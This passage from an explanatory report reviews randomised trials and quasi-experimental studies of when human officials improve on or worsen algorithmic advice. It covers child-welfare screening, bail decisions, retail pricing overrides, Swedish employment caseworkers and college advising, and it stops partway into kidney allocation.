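All six kinds of visit became less frequent, but none of the individual declines had a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. The harm index, which combines the six, was narrowly below it. The researchers had registered the six outcomes in advance but not the method of combining them, and other reasonable methods gave p-values between 0.045 and 0.100. They had not registered the comparison of the worst 1 per cent either.

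Programming errors also disturbed the randomisation. The software overwrote the original assignments of 238 children, whom the researchers dropped. Another 80 children moved from the group without scores to the group with them. If those 80 had all stayed out of hospital, the fall in the harm index would shrink to 0.041 standard deviations and no longer be significant.

For 11 per cent of the children in the group with scores, the teams tried to see the score but the tool was temporarily unavailable. These children fared about the same as those in the group without scores, which supports the result. The tool probably reduced harm, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

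### How the teams' choices changed

The teams appear to have chosen better which children to investigate when they had the score, though they did not investigate more families. At every score, including the high ones, the investigation rate was nearly the same with or without the tool.

Because of the randomisation, the two groups of children started with the same average risk. Among children whose families the teams decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team had the score, although this difference is only marginally significant. The teams seem to have moved investigations towards children in greater danger. Investigators, who did not normally see the score, also found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited in the group with scores, compared with 6 per cent in the other group.

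A high score mostly reflects a family's history, which may include a recent investigation. The agency had investigated 30 per cent of the highest-scoring children within the previous year, so another visit might have added little. Grimon and Mills suggest that the workers considered how much difference a visit would make as well as how high the risk was, which is again the distinction between benefit and need. The trial did not test this suggestion directly.

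When teams had the score, their discussion notes mentioned siblings or custody for about 63 per cent of children, compared with 59 per cent without it. The notes used words about timing, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", for 69 per cent of children with the score and 65 per cent without it. The reduction in harm occurred mainly in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. The researchers think the score saved workers the effort of reconstructing a family's past, so they could focus on what had changed.

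This explanation is plausible, but the differences in wording are small and the researchers chose the groups of words with such explanations in mind. They also could not rule out that a displayed score of any value would have reminded the teams to consider the family's history.

### Differences between groups of children

In this trial, harm without the score was higher among Hispanic children, girls and children from low-income families than among other children. With the score, these gaps were 55 to 82 per cent smaller, but each change could be due to chance. Some American states have held back from such tools because they fear that software trained on past decisions will repeat past discrimination, which is the opposite of what these estimates suggest.

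When teams did not see the score, they were about 43 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children, among those with below-median scores. This gap almost disappeared when teams saw the score. However, the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23. The change was not significant in the preregistered analysis, which used the whole range of scores.

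### Would the score have done as well alone?

The trial had no group in which the score alone determined whether workers investigated, because state law would not have allowed it. Workers must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history and the child's score is low, and they must not investigate an allegation that does not amount to abuse or neglect, even if the child's score is high.

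Grimon and Mills therefore estimated the most the score could have achieved. They took the children whose teams had not seen a score, ranked them by that score, and assumed the agency would investigate the top 30 per cent, which kept the number of investigations the same. They then compared these hypothetical decisions with the real ones.

The next table shows how 100 children would divide if the workers' choices were unrelated to the score, which is close to what happened. The numbers of children are illustrative, but the last column describes the method the researchers actually used.

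| Workers' decision | Decision by score alone | Children | Harm if the score alone decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Investigate | 9 | Same as recorded |
| Do not investigate | Do not investigate | 49 | Same as recorded |
| Investigate | Do not investigate | 21 | Assumed to be the same as recorded |
| Do not investigate | Investigate | 21 | Recorded harm minus the assumed benefit of an investigation |

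The third row favours the score, because it assumes that cancelling the workers' investigations would have hurt nobody. In the fourth row, nobody knows how much good an investigation would have done, so the researchers tried a range of values. If y is a child's recorded harm and R is the assumed benefit, harm after an investigation is

max(y − R, H),

where H is the harm index of a child with no relevant hospital visits. The formula needs this lower limit because an investigation cannot reduce the number of visits below zero.

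When R was less than one standard deviation, which the researchers consider realistic, the teams with the score did better than this best case for the score alone, though the difference could be due to chance. When R was larger, the results were about equal.

The trial therefore does not prove that the teams prevented more harm than the score alone would have. But the score would probably have fallen short of its best case. That case assumes that the investigations the score would have cancelled achieved nothing, while the researchers' main explanation for the trial's results is that well-chosen investigations protect children.

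The comparison also covers only this score, which its designers never meant to decide cases. A program that could read the new allegation might do better. The researchers calculated that a hypothetical program with perfect foresight would outperform the teams if an investigation reduced harm by more than half a standard deviation.

Comparing investigation rates required fewer assumptions, because it did not involve guessing how any child would have fared. Had investigations been based on the score alone, Hispanic and low-income children would have been investigated significantly more often than they were when workers decided without it. The gaps in investigation rates by race, ethnicity, sex and income were all smaller when teams used the score than they would have been under the score alone, although some of these estimates are imprecise.

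Hispanic and low-income children also suffered more harm in the group without scores, so smaller gaps are not necessarily fairer. However, the estimated reduction in harm for these children was no larger with the extra investigations than it was for teams with the score. Grimon and Mills conclude that the extra investigations may not have been justified.

A less drastic policy would require an investigation whenever the score is very high, as a rule in Pittsburgh does. In the Colorado trial, teams did not investigate some children with a score of 20. These children later had harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team lacked the tool, and about 0.1 above when the team had it. A mandatory rule might therefore have helped teams without the tool, but it would have added little for teams that could see the score.

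### What the tool cost and why it may have worked

The tool cost about $280,000 over two years, and maintaining it costs about $15,000 a year after that. Grimon and Mills estimate that it spared about 20 children from maltreatment. At a public cost of at least $62,500 per maltreated child, for things like special education and health care, this would save $1.25 million. Even a quarter of that would cover the initial cost.

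The estimate of 20 children comes from the unregistered comparison of the worst 1 per cent. Many of the children may already have suffered maltreatment, so the government may have had to pay some of these costs anyway. The calculation supports buying the tool but does not show whether the workers are worth their cost, because both groups in the trial had them.

The researchers credit two features of the design. The workers knew exactly what the score left out, so they knew where their own judgement mattered, and they decided in teams. Larger teams reduced some of the gaps between groups of children more than smaller teams did, but the agency did not set team sizes at random. No workers in the trial decided alone, and no version of the software used the allegation, so the trial could not measure how much either feature contributed.

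### One judge and a risk score

The Dane County bail trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, a score that uses the arrested person's age and eight or so facts about criminal history and charges to rate the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent crime. Unlike the Colorado workers, the judge also received a recommendation that he or she could override.

In September 2025, Ben-Michael and colleagues published an analysis of 1,891 first arrests, about 40 per cent of the cases in the trial. One judge decided all of them and saw the recommendation in a randomly chosen half.

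Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it about 5.6 percentage points more often but did not significantly improve the decisions.

When the judge and the recommendation disagreed, the recommendation was usually harsher. If judges had always followed it, they would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail, with no clear difference in how many people committed a new crime after release on a signature bond.

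Whether the judge was better than the score therefore depends on how much each error matters. The judge alone was clearly better than the score alone if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. Below that ratio, the data are inconclusive, including for anyone who thinks a new crime is the worse error. The researchers tried weightings from 0.01 to 100, and none clearly favoured the score.

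The researchers also looked for cases in which the judge should see the recommendation. The best simple rule they found would show it only when the score flagged a risk of violence and the other two ratings were fairly high. This rule would lower the error rate by only about 1 percentage point compared with never showing the recommendation. They also had a language model, Llama 3, make the decisions from the same facts. It too would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge. Llama 3 is much weaker than current models, so this result may not apply to them.

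All these comparisons define an error by what the person would do on a signature bond. Cash bail therefore counts as correct for anyone who would offend on a signature bond, even if that person would also offend after paying cash. The researchers acknowledge this limitation, which means the trial measured how well the judge identified risky people, not how much crime the bail decisions prevented.

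One judge's habits are also weak evidence of how other judges behave. Earlier evidence on the same score is mixed. *Supporting Information for Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, summarises four studies that compared courts before and after reforms that included the score. Two found more releases without bail and no change in missed court dates or new crimes. A third found fewer missed court dates and crimes, while the fourth found that missed court dates eventually increased. The next section covers larger studies without randomisation.

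They also describe a much older randomised trial of a simple risk tool combined with phone reminders. The share of defendants whom judges released without bail rose from 14 to 60 per cent, with no significant change in missed court dates. The reminders may have contributed, so the trial does not show what the tool would have achieved alone.

### Blocking overrides in retail

Two companies have allowed a more direct test of overrides. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, report an experiment at a car parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven decision tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent overall, but increased it for products whose sales were still growing and reduced it for mature and declining products.

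The merchants may have known things about newer products that the sales data did not yet show. For mature products, the tool would have had a longer record to learn from. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) suggests dividing the work accordingly, with buyers choosing which products to stock and the algorithm then distributing them among the shops.

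The second company, Zalando, uses an optimisation system, which makes it closer to the joint plans described earlier. According to *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024), the software forecasts demand for each product in each country at 15 possible discounts. An integer program then chooses discounts of up to 70 per cent to maximise profit while meeting a revenue target. Managers can override a price only by lowering it, and they always propose the same discount for every country.

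The researchers ran two trials in which the company blocked managers' price overrides for randomly chosen groups of products. Before the first, they ranked the overrides by comparing the profit margin the software predicted at the manager's price with the margin it predicted at its own price. That trial lasted 15 days and covered only the half of overrides that ranked lowest. The second lasted 13 days and covered the whole range of products in eight countries. The table shows how blocking affected products that managers had tried to reprice.

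| Overrides blocked | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| First trial: overrides with poor predictions | −60% | +237% |
| Second trial: all overrides | −38% | −13% (not significant) |
| Second trial: worse half by prediction | −21% | +11% (not significant) |
| Second trial: better half by prediction | −51% | −32% |

The 237 per cent increase exaggerates the commercial importance of the first result. With overrides in place, some of these products made a profit and others a loss, so the increase is relative to a small total. The second trial did not clearly reproduce the gain from blocking poor overrides, perhaps because it had too few of them. It did show that the better half of the managers' overrides raised profit, a gain that would have been lost by blocking every override.

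Blocking overrides did not significantly change revenue or profit across all products, since managers had repriced only about 7 per cent of them. But it slightly lowered average prices. The researchers believe the program reduced other prices to balance the higher prices of the products whose discounts the company had blocked. An override in this system can therefore change the prices of products the manager never looked at, much as moving one household can displace others.

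The software could predict which overrides would beat its own prices. The researchers attribute this to the safety limits the program must obey, such as a maximum price change from one week to the next, which protect the company from bad forecasts. A manager can go beyond those limits, and when the forecast also favours a larger discount, the manager's knowledge gives the company a reason to trust the forecast. The poor overrides may come partly from overconfidence and from using the same discount everywhere despite differences between countries.

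If this explanation is right, Zalando might capture some of the same gains by loosening the limits, without asking managers to override anything. The trials did not test this, and they were too short to show what happened to clothes left unsold because the company had blocked a discount.

A prediction of this kind can reduce the share of right recommendations that operators spoil (f in the earlier formula) while keeping many of their useful corrections. An organisation could also use it to decide which overrides need a second opinion, a possible saving discussed in a later section.

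### From profit to welfare

These retail results may not apply to decisions about benefits, housing or children. Shops learn within days whether a price worked and can measure the result in money. In Colorado, the researchers needed hospital records covering more than two years, and those records show only some kinds of harm.

Predicting the quality of an override is also harder in Colorado and at HIAS than at Zalando, whose software estimates what will happen at each possible price. The Colorado score estimates the risk of foster care but not how much an investigation would reduce that risk, so the agency could not use it to calculate the expected loss from a worker's choice. HIAS could calculate this loss with its software, but only from the same employment predictions that staff may be disputing, so it would have to test whether those predictions identify bad overrides.

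A retailer can also accept losses on some products if it gains more on others. But a welfare agency has duties to each person, so a better average outcome does not show that it treated a particular child or family properly. In Colorado, for example, the law requires an investigation of some allegations whatever the expected benefit.

Welfare agencies often have several aims, whereas managers and owners at a retailer broadly agree that the aim is profit. If an override kept relatives together but left one of them without a job, it would count as a failure in a trial that measured only employment, even if the family and the agency both thought it worthwhile. Before randomly blocking overrides, an agency would need to decide which other outcomes to measure, and limit the trial to cases where the law permits either decision.

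## Studies of officials who depart from algorithmic advice

Zalando let researchers block its managers' overrides, but courts and welfare agencies rarely allow this with their officials. Many do, however, assign cases by rota or booking system, so chance largely decides which official gets a case. Researchers can use this to estimate what would have happened if everyone had followed the algorithm, without changing how anyone works. Two such studies, on American bail judges and Swedish employment caseworkers, found that most officials did worse than the advice they overrode. Studies of child protection staff and college advisers are more favourable to human judgement, but neither compared the staff's results with the algorithm's. All four studies concern risk scores rather than joint plans.

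### Reconstructing the algorithm's result

Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants before trial, and 15 per cent of those released then miss court or are arrested for a new crime. A risk score ranks the same 100 people. Researchers ask whether misconduct would have been lower if the judge had released the 80 people with the lowest scores. They keep the number of releases at 80 so that they compare how well the judge and the score pick people, not how lenient they are.

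The judge detained some of those 80 low scorers, so no one can observe how those defendants would have behaved if released (the selective labels problem). But other judges released more of the low scorers they saw. The next table uses invented figures for defendants with scores in the lowest 80 per cent.

| Share of low scorers released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|
| 80% (one group of judges) | 11% |
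| 90% (another group) | 12% |
| 100% (no judge does this) | 13%, if the trend continues |

If cases reach judges at random, low scorers are alike on average across judges, so the 13 per cent estimate applies to every judge. The judge in the example had a misconduct rate of 15 per cent, so departing from the ranking raised misconduct by 2 percentage points.

In general, write r(j) for the share of defendants that judge j releases, M(j) for the misconduct rate among them, and A(r) for the rate the algorithm would achieve by releasing the same share. The effect of the judge's discretion is

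M(j) − A(r(j)),

and a positive figure means that the judge did worse than the algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed this method from earlier work on missing outcomes. Angelova and colleagues published the final version in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, with the same main findings.

The calculation fails if cases do not reach officials at random. If a court sent its most dangerous defendants to its best judges, those judges would look worse than they are. In the bail study, judges covered different shifts, so the researchers compared judges who worked similar shifts in the same period. Defendants' recorded characteristics did not predict which judge they got, though such a check cannot detect differences that nobody recorded. In Sweden, jobseekers book a time slot without knowing who will take the meeting.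 Neither system gave people an obvious way to choose their official.

The trend must also continue up to a release rate of 100 per cent. If judges detain the few low scorers who are dangerous, misconduct could rise steeply as the rate nears 100 per cent, and a straight line would miss it. This risk is smaller when some officials already release nearly everyone. For the lower scores in the bail study, there was generally at least one judge who released every defendant. When the researchers extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants, they still found that at least 87 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm. Without random assignment, they could have said only that the share was between 0 and 98 per cent.

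The studies also require that officials affect outcomes only through the decision under study. This is doubtful for bail judges, who can order drug treatment or supervision as well as release. If those conditions prevent misconduct, a judge who uses them well will appear to be good at assessing risk. Swedish caseworkers have less room to influence outcomes in other ways, because private companies provide the coaching and a separate unit monitors job searches.

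The method allows officials to disagree about who is risky. Many older studies of randomly assigned judges assume that a lenient judge releases everyone a strict judge would, plus some others. That assumption would rule out the differences in skill that the researchers wanted to measure.

### Bail judges

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The software scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest, and recommended detention for anyone with the highest score for a new arrest. Judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain, or 18 per cent overall.

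The officials usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes. The report contained information that the software did not use, such as a detailed description of the charges, whether the defendant had a phone number, and warnings from court staff about mental illness or a threat to a witness.

Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent, higher than it would have been if the algorithm had decided whom to release at the same rates as the judges. The researchers estimate that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 per cent did better, and that 69 per cent did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. The 69 per cent figure has a standard error of 14 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be from about 40 per cent to nearly all.

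The estimates imply that releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants from 15.9 to 14.7 per cent. But the share of all defendants recorded for misconduct would have risen from about 13 to nearly 15 per cent, because more people would have been free to commit it.

These results are less favourable to judges than those of the Dane County trial. In that trial, the score often did worse than the judge because its recommendations were too harsh, whereas Angelova and colleagues let the algorithm release as many people as each judge did. The trial also involved only one judge, who may have been unusually good.

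### What the better judges did differently

The differences between judges persisted. Among 54 judges with enough cases, each additional percentage point by which a judge's early record predicted misconduct above the algorithm's rate was associated with an additional 0.69 points in later cases. But the estimates for individual judges were too noisy to identify the top 10 per cent with confidence. The researchers classed a judge as "high-skill" if the probability that the judge was worse than the algorithm was below 90 per cent, so some judges in this group were probably worse than the algorithm. The group's overall misconduct rate was still 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the rate for the other judges was 3.5 points above it.

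The better judges did not override the algorithm less often, and they did not differ clearly from the others in experience, politics, race or gender. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but this was the only significant result among several characteristics, so it could be due to chance.

Both groups used the facts available to the software in much the same way. The researchers trained a separate model to predict each group's releases from those facts alone, and the two models would have produced almost identical misconduct rates. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, while the others did worse than theirs. This suggests that the better judges gained from information the software lacked, and that the others used such information badly or were inconsistent.

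Some examples come from the written reports. At the same risk score, the weaker judges were more reluctant to release people with no phone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact strongly predicted misconduct. They were also more willing to release people whom court staff had flagged as a threat, although the flag did predict misconduct. The weaker judges required money bail about 10 percentage points more often, while the better judges made more use of supervision and of treatment for drug or alcohol problems. The better judges may therefore have prevented some misconduct as well as predicted it.

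The weaker and better judges also responded differently after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Over the following four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, even though such a case provides almost no information about the next defendant. The better judges' rate hardly changed. Across all judges, the rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and less than 1 point for white defendants, and misconduct did not detectably decrease.

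Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the better ones reported giving more weight to defendants' mental health, addiction and finances when deciding whether to set bail, and less to demographic facts such as race. The sample is small, but the answers fit the court records. The researchers suggest that courts teach judges which extra facts matter and give them regular feedback on people they released. A court could also add the useful facts to the algorithm, which would reduce judges' advantage over it.

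Pressure on judges to follow the algorithm may not help. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing a contested election were much more likely to follow advice to detain just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants changed little. This resembles the fear of contradicting software that McLaughlin and Spiess described in theory. Advice can also make leniency safer for judges. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) found that advice to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions in Kentucky by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. Albright thinks the recommendations changed how much judges stood to lose from some decisions.

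### Swedish employment caseworkers

The Swedish Public Employment Service aims to help the people least likely to find work on their own, but also to raise employment. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) examined 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers in 2022 to see how their departures from an algorithm's advice affected both aims.

The algorithm uses 26 facts about a jobseeker and the local area to predict whether the person will find a job within six months. It recommends a support programme, such as coaching or vocational training, for those with low scores, and independent job search for everyone else. Caseworkers see the recommendation but not the score. They then talk to the jobseeker remotely and decide. The agency put the algorithm's accuracy at 68 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for random classification. It replaced the algorithm with a better version in 2023.

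Caseworkers departed from the advice in about 13.5 per cent of cases. They left 87 per cent of jobseekers to search alone, compared with 91 per cent if they had always followed the advice.

To measure need, Rambjer adapted the bail method and looked at employment among people who searched for work without a programme. If two caseworkers leave the same share of people without a programme, the one whose people find more jobs without it has reserved more of the help for those who would have struggled. On this measure, caseworkers did 1.3 percentage points worse than the algorithm. Twenty per cent of them did better than the algorithm, and 71 per cent did better than random assignment.

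The agency's own rules also moved help away from the people with the lowest scores. They set different cut-offs depending on how long someone had been unemployed, which made programmes more accessible to people who were already long-term unemployed. Rambjer estimates that this led to a loss of about 1 point on the same measure, nearly as much as the caseworkers' departures did. But helping this group is one of the agency's stated priorities, so the agency may consider that loss acceptable.

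Caseworkers who gave less weight to need might still have raised employment by choosing people who would benefit more from a programme. Rambjer tested this by comparing caseworkers who often departed from the advice with those who rarely did. Going from no departures to the average rate lowered the share of jobseekers in full-time work within six months by 1.4 percentage points. At twelve months, the estimated drop was about half as large and could easily be due to chance, partly because Rambjer had data for fewer people. Average earnings were about 3 per cent lower at both points.

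Participants can take longer to find a job simply because a programme leaves them less time to look. Leaving out people who were still in a programme made the estimated losses only slightly smaller. Most of the loss seems to have come from which people caseworkers sent to programmes, rather than how many they sent. The data do not cover a long enough period to show whether some of the training helped participants later.

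Among jobseekers whose caseworkers judged need more accurately than the algorithm, 43 per cent were in work after six months, compared with 38 per cent of those with other caseworkers. This is weaker evidence of skill than it seems, because most jobseekers look for work on their own, and Rambjer used those same people's results to identify the more accurate caseworkers. Among people sent to programmes, those with the more accurate caseworkers were less likely to be in work after a year. Rambjer concludes that these caseworkers were better at predicting who would find work, but not at knowing whom a programme would help.

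### What the recorded reasons add

A caseworker who leaves a promising jobseeker without coaching may have predicted badly or may have had some other aim. Rambjer looked for signs of each explanation in the reasons that the employment service requires caseworkers to give when they reject a recommendation of job search assistance, the coaching programme. The average in the table is 56 per cent, the share of all jobseekers whom Rambjer would expect to find full-time work within six months if everyone searched alone.

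| Reason for leaving the person to search alone | Jobseekers | Employment compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| Has some work already or will start a job soon | 1,164 | +23.5 points |
| Has a good chance of finding work | 502 | +6.8 points |
| Gets help from a body that employers and unions fund | 295 | −16.5 points |
| Sits on a company's board | 448 | −17.5 points |
| Declined the programme | 195 | −32.0 points |

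When caseworkers said that someone was likely to find work, they were right more often than random guessing would have been. Many of the worst results came from cases in which caseworkers were not making a prediction, such as those of company board members, who were not eligible for the programme. Rambjer concludes that poor prediction cannot fully explain the shift away from need, and that caseworkers were partly pursuing other aims.

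The conclusion is plausible, but the recorded reasons cover less than half of the departures. In about 11,000 of some 17,500 departures, caseworkers sent people to a programme when the algorithm had recommended independent search. Caseworkers did not have to explain these decisions, which could have been poor predictions, attempts to choose people who would benefit, or something else. The people for whom caseworkers did record reasons had also usually been unemployed for months, and their caseworkers may have known more about them than about new jobseekers.

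Rambjer could see that departures lowered employment but, without recorded reasons, could not tell what most of the caseworkers had been trying to do. This is a good argument for recording reasons in both directions.

### Natives and immigrants

The algorithm recommended programmes for a much larger share of immigrants than of people born in Sweden. Caseworkers nearly closed the gap, mainly by sending more Swedish-born people to programmes.

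| Share sent to a programme | Algorithm's advice | Caseworkers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Natives | 6.6% | 12.7% |
| Immigrants | 16.1% | 15.3% |

Immigrants had poorer job prospects on average, which justifies some of the algorithm's gap. After adjusting for this, Rambjer estimates that about 7 percentage points of the gap remain, and calls them a bias in favour of immigrants. On that view, the caseworkers made access fairer, but their departures from the algorithm's advice reduced natives' employment within six months and had no clear effect on immigrants' employment.

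It is therefore debatable whether natives gained from the change, because these natives seem to have been worse off with a place on a programme, at least in the short term. The caseworkers also raised the share of men in programmes more than the share of women, which created a gap that the algorithm's advice did not have after the same adjustment.

### Child welfare staff and faulty scores

Judges and caseworkers may predict less accurately than a working algorithm but still notice when an algorithm malfunctions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines this at a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, software showed them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care or be the subject of another report. If the foster care score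 was 18 or more, staff needed a supervisor's approval to close a case without an investigation.

A software fault made some database searches return zeros instead of information about the family, so the screen sometimes showed the wrong score. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with those staff had seen. Most of the errors were small, but some were large enough to change whether a case needed a supervisor's approval.

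| Cases | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All cases marked as needing approval to close | 66% |
| Cases with that mark that should not have had it | 57% |
| Shown a score of 11 to 15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| Shown a score of 11 to 15 that was right or too high | About 30% |

Among cases with the same displayed score, staff were much more likely to investigate when the score was too low. Had they followed the score blindly, they would have investigated these cases at the same rate. Among cases that should have needed a supervisor's approval to close, they investigated about the same share however low the displayed score was, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

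The officials were less good at catching scores that were too high. Outside the top range, there was no clear difference between how often they investigated cases with falsely high scores and cases with correct ones. They investigated 57 per cent of the cases the software had wrongly marked, compared with about 45 per cent of all cases, so the fault may have led to some unnecessary visits.

Staff could read the original records and had heard the caller's account, so they often had facts the software had lost. They had also learned to make these decisions before the software existed, so new staff who had always worked with a score might not do as well. Participants in Sele and Chugunova's Zurich experiment, who had only the same information as the model, were no better at spotting its worst predictions.

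These results do not prove that staff noticed the errors, because someone who relied on the call and the records and paid little attention to the score would produce a similar pattern. But staff did not ignore the software entirely. After its introduction, they investigated more of the cases with high recalculated scores and fewer of those with low ones, while the total share investigated stayed about the same.

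The recalculated score is also a prediction, so a decision that agrees with it may still be wrong. As a further measure, the researchers checked whether the agency opened a case for the family after an investigation. Among families whose displayed score was 11 to 15, the agency opened cases for more than half of those whose score was too low and about 15 per cent of the rest. But agency staff made those decisions, probably with much of the same information. Nobody could see whether the families that staff chose not to investigate needed help, and the study, unlike the Colorado trial, did not measure later injuries or other harm.

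The study therefore supports human review as protection against broken software. It does not show that staff improved on a score that worked properly, which the bail and Swedish studies tested. An agency might accept slightly worse decisions in normal times for this protection, but it should also check for faults automatically, for example with an alarm that goes off when far more families than usual have no recorded history.

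### College advisers

At Georgia State University, software flagged students at risk of falling behind but did not recommend an action that advisers could override, so advisers used their discretion to choose how to help. In *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues analysed the logs of 5,269 meetings that five specially trained advisers held during a randomised trial. These advisers' students had higher grades after four years and a higher graduation rate after six than students who had ordinary advisers.

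The trial tested the alerts, training and closer attention as a package, so it cannot show what the advisers' judgement contributed. Schechtman and colleagues tried to identify that contribution by looking for "expertly targeted" actions. An action qualifies if it helps the student, the adviser chose it because of a fact the algorithm did not have, and that fact made it work better. In one example based on a real case, a student could not walk far because of a medical condition. The adviser worked out a timetable with classrooms close together, and the student got good grades that term.

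The researchers compared students who looked alike in the university's data and checked whether an adviser's action was associated with how the students did later. An association would mean that the action affected the students' results, that the adviser chose it using relevant information missing from the data, or both. The researchers found associations for five kinds of action, including some linked to worse results. From this, they estimate that two-thirds of the advisers' actions were plausibly targeted using expertise.

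"Plausibly" is needed because the researchers also proved that such data can never establish expertise. Suppose advisers send some students to a tutor, and those students get lower marks than similar students. Tutoring may have hurt them, or the advisers may have picked students who had said they were struggling and would have done even worse without tutoring. Both explanations can produce identical records.

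In their written comments, advisers mentioned money problems, career plans and personal difficulties, which suggests that they used information the algorithm lacked. The comments do not measure how much this helped the students. Randomly assigning the kind of help each student received would be a better test, although advisers might object to withholding help that a student obviously needed.

### Why the results differ

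The officials in these studies had very different opportunities to improve on an algorithm.

| Officials | What they knew that the software did not | Whether they learned what happened later | How well the software's target matched the policy's aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail judges | A few extra details in a report | Apparently seldom | Closely |
| Swedish caseworkers | What the jobseeker told them in a meeting | Seldom, since jobseekers had no regular caseworker | Partly: it predicted need, not benefit |
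| Child welfare staff | The call, and records the fault had hidden from the software | Not reported | Partly: it predicted later risk, not whether a visit was justified now |
| College advisers | Repeated conversations with the student | Often, since they followed students over time | Partly: it predicted trouble, not what would help |

The judges had the least to add to the software's predictions. They hardly spoke to defendants, and if someone they had released committed another crime, a different judge usually handled the case. Unsurprisingly, most of them did not beat software designed to predict exactly what the law required them to consider. The advisers had much better chances to learn, and their software did not recommend which kind of help to offer.

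The Swedish results show that overrides may not be useful even when the software's target differs from the policy's aim. The caseworkers had good reason to consider more than need, but they rarely found out how a programme had turned out for a particular person, so they had little chance to learn who benefits.

The pattern across the studies is suggestive, but it partly reflects what the researchers measured. Only the bail and Swedish studies compared officials with an algorithm on outcomes, and officials did worse on average in both. Researchers studying child welfare staff and college advisers looked for signs of useful judgement, which they could have found even if following an algorithm would have produced better results overall.

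### Aims that the outcome leaves out

An official may also score badly on a researcher's measure while pursuing a legitimate goal that the measure omits. A judge might accept a higher risk of a missed court date to avoid separating a mother from her baby, or a caseworker might respect a jobseeker's wish to be left alone.

Angelova and colleagues have the strongest answer, because the law in the city they studied lets bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct. To test whether judges cared more about serious crimes than missed court dates, the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, and 91 per cent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Results were similar when they counted only new violent crimes. The more accurate judges also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release, so the weaker judges were not sacrificing accuracy for racial equality.

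This does not settle whether the law is right to exclude everything else. Someone who thinks a defendant's children should count could defend some of the overrides the study treats as errors, but would have to object to the law as well as the algorithm. Results were also broadly similar within groups of defendants defined by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, so a simple preference for one of these groups is an unlikely explanation. The researchers had no comparable test for family circumstances.

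Rambjer partly answers the objection by measuring need, employment and earnings, and by using the recorded reasons. But these measures leave out jobseekers' preferences, the eligibility rules and the longer-term value of education. The rules tell caseworkers to listen to a jobseeker's objections, but also let them insist on a programme and refer anyone who refuses it for a possible penalty. Leaving 195 people without help because they declined it looks like a poor way to target need, but whether it was a poor decision depends on how much weight the agency should give to their wishes.

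De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that child welfare staff have to consider the allegation and any recent investigation as well as risk. Their data cannot show whether staff were justified or mistaken when they closed a case with a correct high score. Schechtman and colleagues face a similar problem with grades, because an adviser who supports a student's move to a harder subject may have given good advice even if the move lowers the student's marks.

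## Kidneys offered outside the official order

In the United States, software ranks the patients who could receive a kidney from a deceased donor. The nonprofit organisation that recovers the kidney is supposed to offer it to them in that order, but transplant records show that these organisations departed from it for more than a fifth of the kidneys transplanted nationwide in 2024. The operator here is an organisation rather than a single official, and it must decide quickly because a kidney deteriorates outside the body.

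### The match run

The ranked list for each organ is called a match run. The software leaves out patients who are incompatible with the organ and those whose hospital has said in advance that it would refuse such an organ. National rules then rank the rest. For kidneys, waiting time counts most, but children, patients who are hard to match and patients near the donor also get priority.

A match run is a rule-based priority list, not a plan from a solver. If staff skip a patient, that patient loses the chance at that kidney.

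Staff at the procurement organisation offer the kidney to patients' hospitals in list order, and surgeons accept or refuse on their patients' behalf. Meanwhile the kidney accumulates cold ischaemia time, the hours it spends chilled without a blood supply, and too much of it makes the kidney unusable. If staff fear that nobody will accept in time, they may stop following the list and make an "open offer" to a hospital they think will use the kidney. That hospital can give it to any of its patients, as Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*. The hospitals that were skipped may never learn that the kidney was available.

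Staff record a code for each patient they skip, but the codes often don't explain why. Staff chose "other" for more than a million skipped offers between 2020 and 2024, so Yu and colleagues had to search the typed comments for terms such as "aggressive" and "open offer".

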